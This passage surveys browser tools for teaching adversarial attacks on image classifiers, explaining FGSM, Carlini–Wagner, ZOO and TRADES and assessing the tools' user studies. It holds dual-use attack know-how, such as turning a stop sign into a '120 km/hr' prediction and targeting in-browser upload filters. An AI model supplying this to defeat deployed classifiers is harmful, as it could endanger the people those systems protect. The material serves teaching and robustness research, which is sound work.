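Now suppose that an attack lowers the top-left value of map 1 from 8 to 4 and raises the bottom-right value of map 2 from 5 to 9. The scores become 0.25 for "dog" and 1 for "car", and the probability of "dog" falls to 32%. If the page draws the map for whichever class scores highest, the bright spot jumps from the top left to the bottom right when the label flips. Most of this jump comes from switching to the "car" map, which was already brightest at the bottom right before the attack, but a learner might think the attack made the network rely on a different part of the image. To see the attack's own effect, the learner has to compare maps for the same class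 before and after the attack. In this example, the bright spots in both classes' maps stay in place.

The maps are also coarse. Each cell in MobileNet's 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Zhou and colleagues blame a grid of the same size for GoogLeNet's poor results at locating objects. When they removed some of GoogLeNet's layers to get a 14 × 14 grid and retrained the network, its top-five localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%.

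A heat map also does not identify the pattern that the network found in a bright region. *Interactive Heat map demo*, a web page that draws these maps from MobileNet by removing the averaging step, includes a warning about this. A map can show that an attack worked through the lower right of a photograph, but not whether the network detected something like a wheel there.

### The missing derivative

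Lin and Soylu chose MobileNet, which could already classify photographs in the browser, but they could not compute the gradients needed to attack it.

The cause was an operation called depthwise convolution. An ordinary convolution slides a small window over the image and combines all the channels (such as red, green and blue) in one step. MobileNet uses two steps. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, then a 1 × 1 convolution mixes the results. Howard and colleagues found that, compared with a version that uses ordinary convolutions, this design reduced the work per image from 4,866 million multiply-and-add operations to 569 million and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

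To compute a gradient, the library needs a derivative rule for every operation between the pixels and the loss. Writing as nsthorat (2018), in *Add eager mode gradients for ops*, one of the library's developers asked volunteers to supply these rules one operation at a time, and depthwise convolution was on the list. The rule itself isn't difficult. Take a row of inputs f and a filter with three weights a, b and c:

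g₁ = af₁ + bf₂ + cf₃

g₂ = af₂ + bf₃ + cf₄

g₃ = af₃ + bf₄ + cf₅

The input f₃ affects all three outputs, so its gradient adds up three contributions:

∂J/∂f₃ = c · ∂J/∂g₁ + b · ∂J/∂g₂ + a · ∂J/∂g₃

The gradient has to pass back through all 13 of MobileNet's depthwise layers to reach the pixels, and without the rule it could not get past the last one. Lin reports that the TensorFlow.js community added the rule after Nikhil Thorat, a lead developer of the library, confirmed that it was missing.

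Lin and Soylu planned to add more features, including adversarial training and a control for choosing among 1,000 target classes. Song built a target menu into his tool two years later.

### adversarial.js: four models and a menu of attacks

Song released adversarial.js in November 2020, while he was a graduate student at the University of Tokyo. It is a code library and a demo page. On the page, the learner picks a model and a sample image and runs the model on the image. The learner then chooses a target class and an attack, and presses "Generate".

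*Non-Technical FAQ*, the question-and-answer page that goes with the demo, describes the four models:

- For handwritten digits (MNIST), a very small network with 128 hidden units
- For German traffic signs (GTSRB), a small network with two convolutional layers
- For small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), a standard convolutional network
- For larger photographs (ImageNet), the largest ready-made version of MobileNet V2

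The attacks and their default settings come from the code documentation for adversarial.js.

| Attack | Norm | Targeted or untargeted | Default settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | L∞ | Both | ε = 0.1 |
| Basic Iterative Method (BIM) | L∞ | Both | ε = 0.1, 10 steps of 0.01 |
| JSMA | L0 | Targeted | At most 28 pixels |
| One-pixel JSMA | L0 | Targeted | At most 28 pixels |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | L2 | Targeted | c = 5, κ = 1, 100 steps, no maximum size |

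The documentation also lists PGD as a name for BIM, but BIM starts from the original image, whereas Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point near it. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly the budget of 0.1, so a pixel reaches its limit only if all ten steps change it in the same direction.

One-pixel JSMA is Song's own simplification. It changes one pixel at a time, the one that most affects the target's probability, instead of searching for the best pair. He was surprised that it worked equally well. This is probably because he, unlike Papernot and colleagues, calculates JSMA from the probabilities after softmax, which leaves only each pixel's effect on the target to compare. The best pair is then the two best single pixels, so there is little to gain from searching for pairs.

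### From "Stop" to "120 km/hr"

In *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples* (2020), Song shows an altered stop sign that the tool's traffic-sign model classifies as a "120 km/hr" sign with 99.9% confidence. To try this, the learner selects the traffic-sign model and the stop sign, sets the target to "120 km/hr", picks an attack and waits a few seconds. The altered sign appears next to the original with the new prediction. Another button shows the perturbation alone, magnified to make it visible.

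With targeted FGSM, the program takes one step of size ε towards the target. The learner decides how large the change will be and finds out whether it is enough. In an optimisation-based attack such as Carlini and Wagner's, the learner decides what the answer will be, and the program looks for a small change that produces it. It minimises this expression:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty for not reaching the target, and c sets how heavily the penalty counts. Carlini and Wagner calculate f from the logits Z:

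f(x′) = max( highest Z among the other classes − Z of the target, −κ )

While "Stop" scores higher than "120 km/hr", f is positive, and the program keeps changing the image to reduce it. Once "120 km/hr" leads by κ, f stays at −κ even if the lead grows, so the program can lower the total further only by making the perturbation smaller.

The next table uses the default settings c = 5 and κ = 1 and invented scores, with all other signs scoring too low to matter.

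| Stage | Size ‖δ‖² | Score for "Stop" | Score for "120 km/hr" | f | Total ‖δ‖² + 5f | Confidence in "120 km/hr" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 0 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 35 | 0.1% |
| Partway | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 27% |
| Target leads by κ | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 73% |
| Pushed further | 6 | 3 | 10 | −1 | 1 | 99.9% |

The third row has the lowest total, so the program selects it over the fourth, even though the model is much more confident in the fourth. To reach 99.9% with this attack, a user would normally raise κ to about 7. Song doesn't name the attack he used on his stop sign. BIM could also have produced the result, because it keeps raising the target's probability until its last step. With either attack, the 99.9% figure depends partly on the settings, so it isn't a measure of how weak the model is.

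The program also has to keep every pixel between black (0) and white (1). Carlini and Wagner do this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and letting the optimiser adjust w. They also tested seven versions of f on digits. The best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, the ordinary training loss that most earlier work had used.

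The browser version is a rough copy of the original attack. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 optimisation steps for each. adversarial.js takes 100 steps with a single value, 5 by default. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack always succeeded when c was above 1, but changed the image more than necessary. The default therefore makes sense for a demo that has to work within seconds, but the result may not be the smallest change that fools the model.

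*Non-Technical FAQ* says the demo can force networks to "predict anything we want", but TechTalks found that attacks often failed to reach the chosen class and only lowered the model's confidence in the correct one. The two accounts are compatible because the FAQ claims constant success only for Carlini and Wagner's attack and calls FGSM weak. The failures are useful in a lesson because a learner who sees FGSM fail on the stop sign can switch to a stronger attack without changing anything else.

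### What each design makes visible

With AdVis.js, a learner can see how small a change is enough to fool a classifier. But FGSM determines the new label, which is often close in meaning to the old one. A learner who sees one breed of dog classified as another may think the error is an understandable mistake.

The target menu in adversarial.js lets the learner choose which wrong label to aim for. If the same stop sign can be classified as "120 km/hr" or some other sign at the learner's choice, its resemblance to any one of them can't explain the error. The menu also makes the security problem clear, because an attacker usually wants a particular result. However, the learner loses the gradual view, because the page shows only a before and an after, with no heat map.

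A teacher could use both tools, perhaps starting with the slider on a photograph from someone's phone, then having the class use the menu to look for the hardest target. TechTalks presents the traffic-sign example as a self-driving car speeding past a stop sign, and labels this hypothetical. The example needs some care, because the demo feeds exact pixel values to a two-layer network. It doesn't test whether the change would still fool the network when captured by a camera, or how a car's other systems would respond.

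### Does a public attack demo help attackers?

Song wrote the tool to raise awareness. He argues that few practitioners defend their systems because most of the knowledge is "locked inside research literature". He hopes an easy demo will persuade owners of real systems to consider the risks and defences.

*Non-Technical FAQ* addresses the concern that the demo also teaches attackers. It answers that open-source libraries speed up research, that several widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks already existed, and that adversarial.js is meant to provide an understandable demo and build awareness.

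Good evidence supports the point about research. Defensive distillation, a method of protecting networks, had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried, and published their code so that others could test their own defences. Without strong public attacks, developers might have gone on trusting a defence that didn't work. This supports giving tools to researchers, but it doesn't automatically justify a web page for everyone.

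Song advertises that his demo needs no installation or manual. If that makes attacks easier for students, it does the same for everyone else, so the fact that other tools already existed is less reassuring than it seems. The danger is limited, though, because the demo leaves most of the work to the attacker. Its attacks are white-box, so they need the weights of the target system, and the attacker must also get the altered image into that system intact. Examples made on one model sometimes fool another, but the Python libraries are better for anyone planning to rely on that.

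Models that run in web pages are the exception, because their weights are already on the visitor's computer and the attack functions in adversarial.js accept other TensorFlow.js models as well as the four in the demo. A website that filters uploads with a classifier in the browser would be an easy target, though a visitor who controls the browser could often bypass the filter without an adversarial example. The added risk seems small, and Song's case for publishing is convincing, more because of the demo's limits than because other libraries came first.

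It is much less clear whether the demo achieves its purpose. Searches for AdVis.js and adversarial.js by name found no study of what people learn from either tool, or of whether any system owner improved a defence after using one.

The demos may no longer run. Static pages need little maintenance, but browsers change and web addresses lapse, and AdVis.js moved to a new address after its launch. A teacher should test both pages on the school's computers before planning a lesson around them. If the AdVis.js page is down, a teacher can run the public code locally using the commands Lin and Soylu give, but this requires the kind of installation that the browser version was meant to avoid.

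## AdvEx (2023): from one image to a whole dataset, with a test of learning

AdvEx, a web application from the University of Waterloo in Canada, attacks a whole test set of small photographs and shows the effect on all of them together. With AdVis.js and adversarial.js, a learner can see an attack fool the model on one image, such as a stop sign classified as "120 km/hr", but not how often the same attack would work on other images. AdvEx is also the only tool described so far whose designers tested what people learned from it.

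### Why one image is not enough

An attack's success depends on the image and its class, the network's design and training, and the attack itself. You et al. (2023) therefore argue that a few examples can't represent a whole dataset.

Testing an attack on only a few images can mislead a learner. In one AdvEx demonstration, an undefended network still classifies 57% of the test photographs correctly under FGSM with ε = 0.03. Someone who tries three photographs at random has an 8% chance of seeing the network get all three wrong and a 19% chance of seeing it get all three right. So to more than a quarter of such learners, the attack would seem to work either always or never.

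*FGSM Explainer*, an earlier prototype by Guo, Tse and colleagues, already went beyond single images. It attacked 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes, and showed the results side by side for VGG-16 and VGG-19, versions of one standard network design with 16 and 19 layers. Guo and colleagues did not test the prototype on users. They describe an imaginary developer, Bob, who sees that VGG-19 scores marginally lower than VGG-16 under attack and takes this as proof that it is less robust.

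Bob is too confident. With 100 photographs, a score of around 57% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a small gap could easily be luck. With the full test set of 10,000, the standard error is about half a point.

### Five design goals

Before building AdvEx, You and colleagues interviewed three people who had studied adversarial attacks and three who taught the subject, for 60 to 90 minutes each. None of the six had ever used a visualisation tool for attacks. From these interviews and earlier research, You and colleagues drew up five goals:

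1. Show the effect of an attack at several levels, from the whole dataset down to one image. A teacher remarked that comparing two images leaves it unclear why the model gets one of them wrong.
2. Support different attacks and classifiers, so that users can swap in the ones they want to study.
3. Let learners compare how well two models resist the same attack.
4. Let learners change the perturbation size and watch what happens. One of the three learners expected this to make the tool feel more like a game.
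5. Explain the attack one step at a time, because the mathematics in research papers puts beginners off.

The second goal explains much of AdvEx's design. The tool needs only a model's predictions and one list of numbers from a late layer, so it can work with most image classifiers, whereas Bluff is tied to one network architecture.

### What the learner sees

The AdvEx demonstration uses CIFAR-10, whose test photographs measure 32 × 32 pixels and belong to ten classes, such as airplanes, automobiles and birds. AdvEx gives each class its own colour, which limits it to about 12 classes because people struggle to tell more colours apart.

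Two small bar charts on the left, one per model, each show accuracy on the original photographs and robust accuracy at the chosen setting. A slider for the perturbation size and an attack button are below them.

Two scatterplots fill the middle of the screen, again one per model. Each dot represents a photograph, with the left half coloured by its true class and the right half by its predicted class, so a correctly classified photograph has a single colour. When the learner presses the attack button, the dots move and many of their right halves change colour. If airplanes are red and automobiles are orange, an airplane that the model now misclassifies as an automobile changes from all red to half red, half orange. The learner can also select a group of dots and follow it as the perturbation grows, and AdvEx highlights the same photographs in the other model's plot.

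Ten thousand dots would overlap, so AdvEx divides the plot into a grid and draws a dot for one sampled photograph in each cell, using a finer grid as the learner zooms in. It picks a photograph with the cell's most common predicted class. This keeps the plot readable but can hide errors. If the attack fools a third of the photographs in a cell, the dot may still show the class predicted before the attack. The bars count every photograph, so they are a better measure of the attack's effect.

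Clicking a dot shows the original photograph, the perturbation and the altered version. A bar chart compares the model's confidence in each class before and after the attack. This view resembles Adversarial-Playground. From here the learner can also start a step-by-step explanation of the attack, using either the selected photograph or the default example. Each step has a short text and an animation, and appears only after the previous step has finished.

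AdvEx also includes a tutorial that introduces the screen, and longer written explanations of adversarial attacks appear below the plots. If a learner has ignored an important feature for ten minutes, an animated arrow points to it.

### A slider with four positions

Whoever sets up AdvEx runs the attacks beforehand at a few perturbation sizes, and the slider selects among the stored results. In the demonstration, the sizes are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for FGSM and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for ZOO, a black-box attack.

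A browser couldn't attack thousands of photographs between two movements of a slider, so it makes sense to store the results. Storing them also makes slow attacks as easy to display as fast ones. But it also means learners can't upload their own photographs or see exactly where a prediction flips. One of the teachers had hoped learners would find this threshold, but with four slider positions they can only tell that it lies, for instance, between 0.01 and 0.02. AdVis.js is better for finding the threshold.

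A learner who switches between the two attacks also has to remember that FGSM's slider limits the L∞ norm, while ZOO's limits the L2 norm. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If FGSM changes each of them by 0.01, its weakest setting, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55, which is more than ZOO's strongest setting allows. At 0.03, FGSM's perturbation is more than three times the size of ZOO's largest by the same measure.

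### ZOO: estimating the gradient from outputs

ZOO stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimisation that uses only a function's values and not its derivatives. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need its confidence scores. As You and colleagues describe it, the attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises an expression of the same form as Carlini and Wagner's:

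‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

As before, f is the penalty for not yet fooling the model. Carlini and Wagner compute its gradient by backpropagation, but ZOO has to estimate it using finite differences.

To estimate the entry for one pixel value, the program makes that value slightly larger and then slightly smaller, and compares the results:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is an image that contains 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose h is 0.01, and f is 2.304 with the brighter value and 2.296 with the darker one. The estimate is then 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.4. Brightening this value raises f, so the attack darkens it.

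Each estimate takes two queries to the model, so a complete gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph would take 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries. A white-box attacker gets all the entries from a single backward pass. Attacking 10,000 photographs with estimated gradients takes so many queries that it is better done in advance.

Experts who tried AdvEx noticed that the two attacks have different effects. You et al. quote one who saw ZOO push photographs towards the nearest class, while FGSM scattered them across many classes. Another saw that ZOO left the new class only just ahead of the old one. Both observations fit the formulas. ZOO's formula penalises distance from the original image, which favours stopping just beyond the closest boundary. FGSM takes its full step in whatever direction raises the loss, regardless of which class the image ends up in.

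A third expert found that most errors under ZOO appeared between 0 and 0.1, and concluded that the attack finds the smallest perturbation that works. The slider shows only that a change of 0.1 is enough for most of the photographs that ZOO fools. The smallest sufficient change could be anywhere below that.

The choice of attack can also affect which model looks better. One expert observed that ResNet beat VGG under FGSM but lost this advantage under ZOO. A learner who sees only one attack could easily misjudge which model is more robust.

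### The same network with and without TRADES

The clearest comparison in AdvEx is between two copies of ResNet-34, a network with 34 layers. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Because the architecture is the same, any difference in how the two respond comes from their training.

*Panda or Gibbon?* (2024), an interactive web article by You and Zhao, takes beginners through this comparison and explains the loss that TRADES minimises:

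L(f(X), Y) + β · max L(f(X), f(X′)), over all X′ within ε of X

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the model's prediction f(X) with the correct label Y. For the second term, the training program searches within the budget for an altered image X′ whose prediction differs as much as possible from the prediction for X, then penalises that difference. β sets how much the second term counts.

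The second term only penalises the model for changing its answer. It doesn't use the correct label, whereas basic adversarial training would use it here. A model that gave the same answer to every photograph would incur no penalty from the second term, so the first term is needed to make the answers correct.

The next table applies the formula to two invented networks, one photograph and two possible classes. It measures the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal.

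| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct class, original photograph | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the correct class, worst altered photograph | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| First term: ordinary loss | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Second term: difference between the two predictions | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| Total with β = 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Total with β = 1 | 1.39 | 0.19 |

With β = 0, training favours network A, which is more confident about the original photograph but gives the wrong answer under attack. With β = 1, it favours network B, which is less confident about the original but keeps its answer under attack. In this example, the preference switches from A to B at β ≈ 0.08.

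As the learner raises ε, the dots of the standard ResNet-34 move quickly towards the centre of the plot and its accuracy falls to 57%, while the dots of the TRADES network hardly move. The perturbations that FGSM computes for the TRADES network also contain shapes that resemble the object in the photograph, unlike those for the standard network. *Panda or Gibbon?* takes this as a sign that the TRADES network relies more on features that people can recognise. That's a reasonable guess, though the perturbation shows only whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

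The 57% could mislead a learner, however. Mądry and colleagues' *defended* network scored 56% under FGSM with almost the same budget. The networks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that FGSM is too weak to show how fragile an undefended model is. The standard ResNet-34 would probably score far lower under PGD. A teacher setting up AdvEx can load PGD instead of FGSM, which would be worth the effort for this comparison.

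### What the scatterplot can distort

Each dot's position comes from its photograph's embedding, the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer. For ResNet-34 this list has 512 entries. Whoever sets up AdvEx can choose between two common methods for reducing them to two coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. The other method, t-SNE, turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities that two photographs are neighbours, then arranges the dots so that neighbours stay close together.

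Neither method can preserve all the distances. Ten points can all be equally far from one another in a space of nine or more dimensions, but on a flat surface at most three can. So even if a network kept its ten classes equally far apart, the plot would have to place some closer together than others.

*Panda or Gibbon?* contains an example of this. Its plot of the standard ResNet-34 shows birds and automobiles close together, which the article notes looks odd. The network may represent birds and automobiles similarly, as a learner might conclude, or the two clusters may be neighbours only because the plot had to place each one somewhere.

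The article also warns that a t-SNE layout can change with the starting positions, that the method assumes the data are roughly flat at small scales, that it may recover clusters only partly, and that a real class may not appear as a separate cluster. Guo and colleagues had also acknowledged that the projection loses information.

AdvEx runs the projection several times and averages the results, so that the dots' movements mostly reflect changes in the model's embeddings rather than chance. This helps if the runs agree on the rough layout. If one run puts a cluster on the left and another puts it on the right, the average lies in the middle, where neither run had it. Averaging also doesn't fix the more basic problem that t-SNE positions every dot in relation to the others, so a dot can move because its neighbours' embeddings have changed, even when its own barely has.

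AdvEx suggests that learners can use a background map of coloured hexagons to spot decision boundaries quickly, but I would be wary of using the map that way.

The projection creates the line where two colours meet on the screen, so a dot's distance from that line may not match how close the photograph is to changing class. The same caution applies to the expert's observation that ZOO pushed photographs towards the "nearest" class. A dot's colour is more reliable than its position because the colour comes directly from the model's prediction.

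### The test with twelve learners

You and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 21 to 31 from a local university, ten men and two women. All had completed at least one machine-learning project but knew little or nothing about adversarial attacks. Each session took about an hour:

1. The participant answered nine questions. Four were control questions about basic machine learning, and five were about material that AdvEx teaches.
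2. The participant had five minutes for the tutorial and then up to 30 minutes to explore FGSM freely. You and colleagues had announced a second quiz.
3. The participant rated the tool on six questions.
4. The participant answered 19 questions, made up of the original nine and ten new ones about material that AdvEx teaches.

Each participant received $15, and the three best performers received another $10. One of the researchers who developed TRADES helped write the quizzes.

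You and colleagues excluded two participants who got fewer than half of the control questions right in the first quiz. The other ten used AdvEx for 16.17 minutes on average, about half the time they were allowed. The reported standard deviation is only 0.21 minutes, or 13 seconds. That is hard to believe when participants could stop whenever they liked, and it may be a mistake in the units.

The next table gives the results for these ten. In a paired t-test, t is the average change divided by its standard error. It is negative for a gain because the test subtracts the second score from the first. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect.

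| Questions | First quiz | Second quiz | Paired t-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control (the same 4 both times) | 85% | 82.5% | t = 1.0, p = 0.34344 |
| Taught by AdvEx (5, then 15) | 50% | 93.33% | t = −6.482, p = 0.00011 |
| Whole quiz (9, then 19) | 65.56% | 91.05% | t = −5.264, p = 0.00052 |

The participants also liked the tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating was 6 for having learned about attacks, recommending AdvEx, how well it complemented the text, engagement and enjoyment, and 1.5 for stress. One participant, who rated engagement at 4, wanted to write code, and another wanted to see more of how the gradients work.

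### What seven experts thought

In a separate study, You and colleagues asked seven experts, six of them with teaching experience, to explore FGSM and ZOO on four models. The experts had 30 minutes per attack and commented aloud as they worked. All seven considered AdvEx useful for teaching and easy to learn. They particularly valued the comparison of models, and two said the tool would save learners from writing code for each new attack.

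They also found two practical faults. Once the attack has started, it is hard to tell which photographs the model had already misclassified. AdvEx also can't show the same model at two perturbation sizes side by side. You et al. accept both criticisms and suggest marking the two kinds of error with different shapes.

The praise deserves somewhat less weight because two of the seven experts had also been among the teachers whose interviews shaped the design goals, so they were judging a tool built partly to their own wishes. Experts can also only predict what beginners will understand. *AdvEx* (You, 2023), a thesis on the same system, also presents it as useful to experienced practitioners for inspecting models. The interviews are more direct evidence for that use, since the experts inspected models themselves.

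### How far the learning result goes

The reported gain compares scores on a five-question quiz with scores on a 15-question quiz that repeated those five and added ten new ones. The new questions might have been easier, but that can't explain the whole gain. Participants averaged 93.33% on the second quiz, or 14 of 15 correct. Even if every mistake fell on the five repeated questions, the average on those would be 4 correct, up from 2.5 on the first quiz. So participants improved by at least 30 percentage points on identical questions.

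The sample is small, but the gain on taught questions is large enough that testing more participants is unlikely to make it disappear. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported t-value runs from about 28 to 58 points. It's less clear whether the result applies to other people, because the participants were all volunteers from one university with some training in the field.

It is unclear what caused the gain. The tutorial explains what an adversarial attack is, the text below the plots covers the subject in more depth, and the step-by-step view also contains explanations. Participants could have found some of the answers by reading, without learning anything from the moving dots. They had also seen five of the questions beforehand and knew that another quiz was coming, with prize money for the best scores. The flat scores on the control questions suggest that participants didn't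 simply try harder the second time, but they can't separate the effect of the plots from the effect of the text.

A comparison group could have done so, but You and colleagues give three reasons for not having one. First, Adversarial-Playground offers only a fraction of what a single part of AdvEx does, and Bluff serves a different purpose. Second, they intend AdvEx to supplement ordinary teaching, so they consider a comparison with passive teaching inappropriate. Third, the evaluations of two earlier teaching tools took the same approach.

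The argument about Bluff is fair, but the other two are weak. A tool with fewer features is a good baseline for testing whether the extra features help. And if AdvEx is meant to supplement teaching, the obvious test needs no rival tool, because it can compare a group given a text with a group given the same text plus AdvEx, for the same total time.

Participants also took the second quiz in the same session, minutes after closing the tool. The scores therefore don't show what they would remember a week later, or whether they would build safer models, which is what You and colleagues are aiming for.

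The boldest claim in the study is that AdvEx also works for people without basic knowledge of machine learning. You and colleagues base this on repeating the tests with all 12 participants, where the taught score rose from 51.67% to 90% (t = −5.88, p = 0.00011). But ten of those 12 are the same people as before. The claim really depends on the two whom they had excluded, and their scores follow from the published averages:

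| Average score | Ten retained participants | Two excluded participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control questions, first quiz | 85% | 25% |
| Control questions, second quiz | 82.5% | 50% |
| Taught questions, first quiz | 50% | 60% |
| Taught questions, second quiz | 93.33% | 73% |

The two excluded participants started ahead of the others on the taught questions and gained only about 13 points, compared with 43 for the rest. With only two people and different questions the second time, a gain that small could be chance. They also weren't complete beginners, since everyone in the study had finished at least one machine-learning project. At most, their results suggest that AdvEx works less well for people with a weak grasp of the basics.

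## Bluff (2020) and other tools that show the inner layers

AdvEx shows how an attack changes the predictions for thousands of photographs, but not what happens inside the network. Bluff, a web page from the Georgia Institute of Technology, shows part of this. The learner picks an original class and a target class, such as giant panda and armadillo. The page draws a diagram of the neurons that respond most strongly to ordinary panda images, to ordinary armadillo images, and to panda images that an attack has altered so that the network classifies them as armadillos.

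Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built *Bluff* around InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon. They attack it with targeted PGD under an L2 budget, at ten strengths up to 0.5. They don't state the pixel scale, so a learner can't compare these strengths with the ε of other tools. Each "neuron" in *Bluff* is a whole feature map, the same kind of grid that AdVis.js combines into a heat map.

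### How Bluff chooses what to draw

For the panda and the armadillo, the program uses three kinds of image: ordinary pandas, ordinary armadillos, and attacked pandas that InceptionV1 labels "armadillo". The attacked pandas form a separate set for each strength, and there can be more than 900 attacked images for a class. The program then goes through the network's nine main layers and takes these steps in each:

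1. Run every image through the network and record the largest value in each neuron's grid. This measures how strongly the neuron responds to any part of the image.
2. Take the median of these values over all the images in a set. Das and colleagues call the result the neuron's importance for that set.
3. Keep the ten most important neurons for pandas, the ten most important for armadillos, and the five most important for attacked pandas at each strength.

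If Cᵢ is the neuron's grid for image i, its importance is:

importance = medianᵢ ( max Cᵢ(x, y) over all cells (x, y) )

A neuron's colour in the diagram depends on which of these lists it is on. The next table shows an invented layer of five neurons at one attack strength, where the program keeps only the top two neurons for each set.

| Neuron responds to | Importance, pandas | Importance, armadillos | Importance, attacked pandas | Colour in the diagram | Change under attack |
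| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-and-white patches | 9 | 1 | 4 | Green (original class only) | −5 |
| Dark eyes on a pale face | 7 | 6 | 6 | Orange (both classes) | −1 |
| Scales | 1 | 8 | 5 | Blue (target class only) | +4 |
| Brown birds | 2 | 3 | 7 | Red (attacked images only) | +5 |
| Grass | 3 | 2 | 3 | Not drawn | 0 |

The last column is the importance for attacked pandas minus the importance for ordinary ones. Bluff can highlight the neurons with the largest increases, which Das and colleagues call excited, or the largest decreases, which they call inhibited.

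Curved lines connect neurons in neighbouring layers, and wider lines mean stronger connections. To measure a connection, the program takes the part of the convolution filter that links the two neurons, slides it over the first neuron's grid and records the largest result for each image. The connection's score is the median of these results. If the filter is a single weight of 0.5 and the first neuron's highest value for an image is 6, the result for that image is 3.

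InceptionV1's neurons never output negative numbers, so a connection with only negative weights can't score above zero. The lines therefore show which neurons help to activate others, but not which ones help to suppress them. An attack could work either way. Bluff can highlight a panda neuron whose activation has dropped, but the lines won't show the learner what suppressed it.

The full diagram has nine rows, with the last layer at the top, and sorts neurons into four groups by colour. Hovering over a neuron shows parts of real photographs that activate it strongly and a feature visualisation, an artificial image that a program has adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. A small chart shows how the neuron's activation changes with attack strength. Das and colleagues computed the neurons and connections in advance on a workstation with eight graphics processors, so the browser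 only has to draw them. This keeps the page usable on an ordinary laptop, but learners must use prepared classes instead of their own photographs.

### What Massif could not separate

Bluff grew out of Massif, a prototype that Das, Park and colleagues (2020) tried on the same network with a targeted Fast Gradient Method, a close relative of FGSM. Massif sorts neurons into three groups. Suppressed neurons respond to ordinary panda images but not to attacked ones, emphasized neurons do the reverse, and shared neurons respond to both.

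Massif has no separate set of ordinary armadillo images, so it can't show whether an emphasized neuron is one that armadillos normally activate or one that responds only to the attack. Bluff colours the first kind blue and the second red, and its most surprising findings are about the red neurons.

Massif also sorts neurons by vulnerability, or how much their activation changes under a weak attack. In Das and colleagues' example, an imaginary user, Hailey, finds three emphasized neurons in a late layer that seem to detect scales, baskets and bumpy textures. The scales neuron reacts to the weakest attacks, so she decides to protect it first. It is sensible to inspect the neurons in that order, but a neuron that reacts to weak attacks isn't necessarily responsible for the wrong label.

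### Blue birds and a thousand cuts

In one of Bluff's usage scenarios, PGD makes the network classify diamondback rattlesnakes as vine snakes. Some of the neurons the attack activates respond to snakes in general, and others to green leaves and green bumps, which fits a green snake that lives among leaves. But the attack also activates several neurons that seem to detect the colour blue, including one that responds to blue birds. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack uses these as an alternative route to the vine snake neurons, and that a defence might block that route.

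In the panda scenario, the attack activates a neuron for brown birds. Das and colleagues think that a small, round, brown body looks more like an armadillo than a panda, and that this neuron helps activate later ones for scales, bumps and mesh.

Bluff can also compare two attack strengths in one diagram. It draws each neuron as two nested rectangles, colouring the inner one if the weaker attack activates the neuron and the outer one if the stronger attack does. For the snakes, Das and colleagues compared strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 among the 30% most activated neurons in each layer. They counted the red neurons, which are important to neither class without an attack, and found the same pattern in two other pairs of classes.

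| Original class → target class | Red neurons, weaker attack | Red neurons, stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamondback → vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance → street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda → armadillo | 29 | 8 |

The red neurons in the snake example respond to things as unrelated as spider legs and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by combining many unrelated features, which they call "death by a thousand cuts".

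Part of this pattern may come from how Bluff counts. It includes only successful attacks, and a weaker attack presumably succeeds on fewer images, so the two columns may cover different snake images, with the left column limited to those easiest to misclassify. Comparing both strengths on the same images would remove this problem. Each strength also gets the same number of places on the list, so if a strong attack fills more of them with the target's own neurons, fewer are left for red ones. Three pairs are also a small sample from a network with a thousand classes.

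Neither paper reports a user study. Das and colleagues mention positive feedback on Bluff from researchers, students and collaborators, and say they plan to test it properly. They planned a more ambitious study for Massif. Students would delete neurons to make the network more robust, and the researchers would measure how much this reduced the attack's success, with surveys before and after. That would have tested both what users learned and whether the neurons they chose mattered.

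### CNN Explainer: how the network works without an attack

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is for people who don't yet know what a convolutional layer does. Several of the people who made Bluff also worked on it. It runs a small network called Tiny VGG in the browser, on a sample image or one the learner uploads. Tiny VGG sorts images into ten everyday classes, such as pizza, koala and espresso, and gets 70.8% of its validation images right.

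The opening view shows every layer's output as small heat maps joined by lines. Clicking a heat map opens an animation of the filter sliding across its input, and another click shows the multiplication and addition with the actual numbers. Wang and colleagues chose this structure after interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 people who had studied such networks. A central difficulty was connecting one layer's arithmetic with the structure of the whole network.

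They left out gradients and training because these would need a different design. A learner can therefore follow an image forward to its prediction but can't see how an attacker would work backwards from the loss to the pixels.

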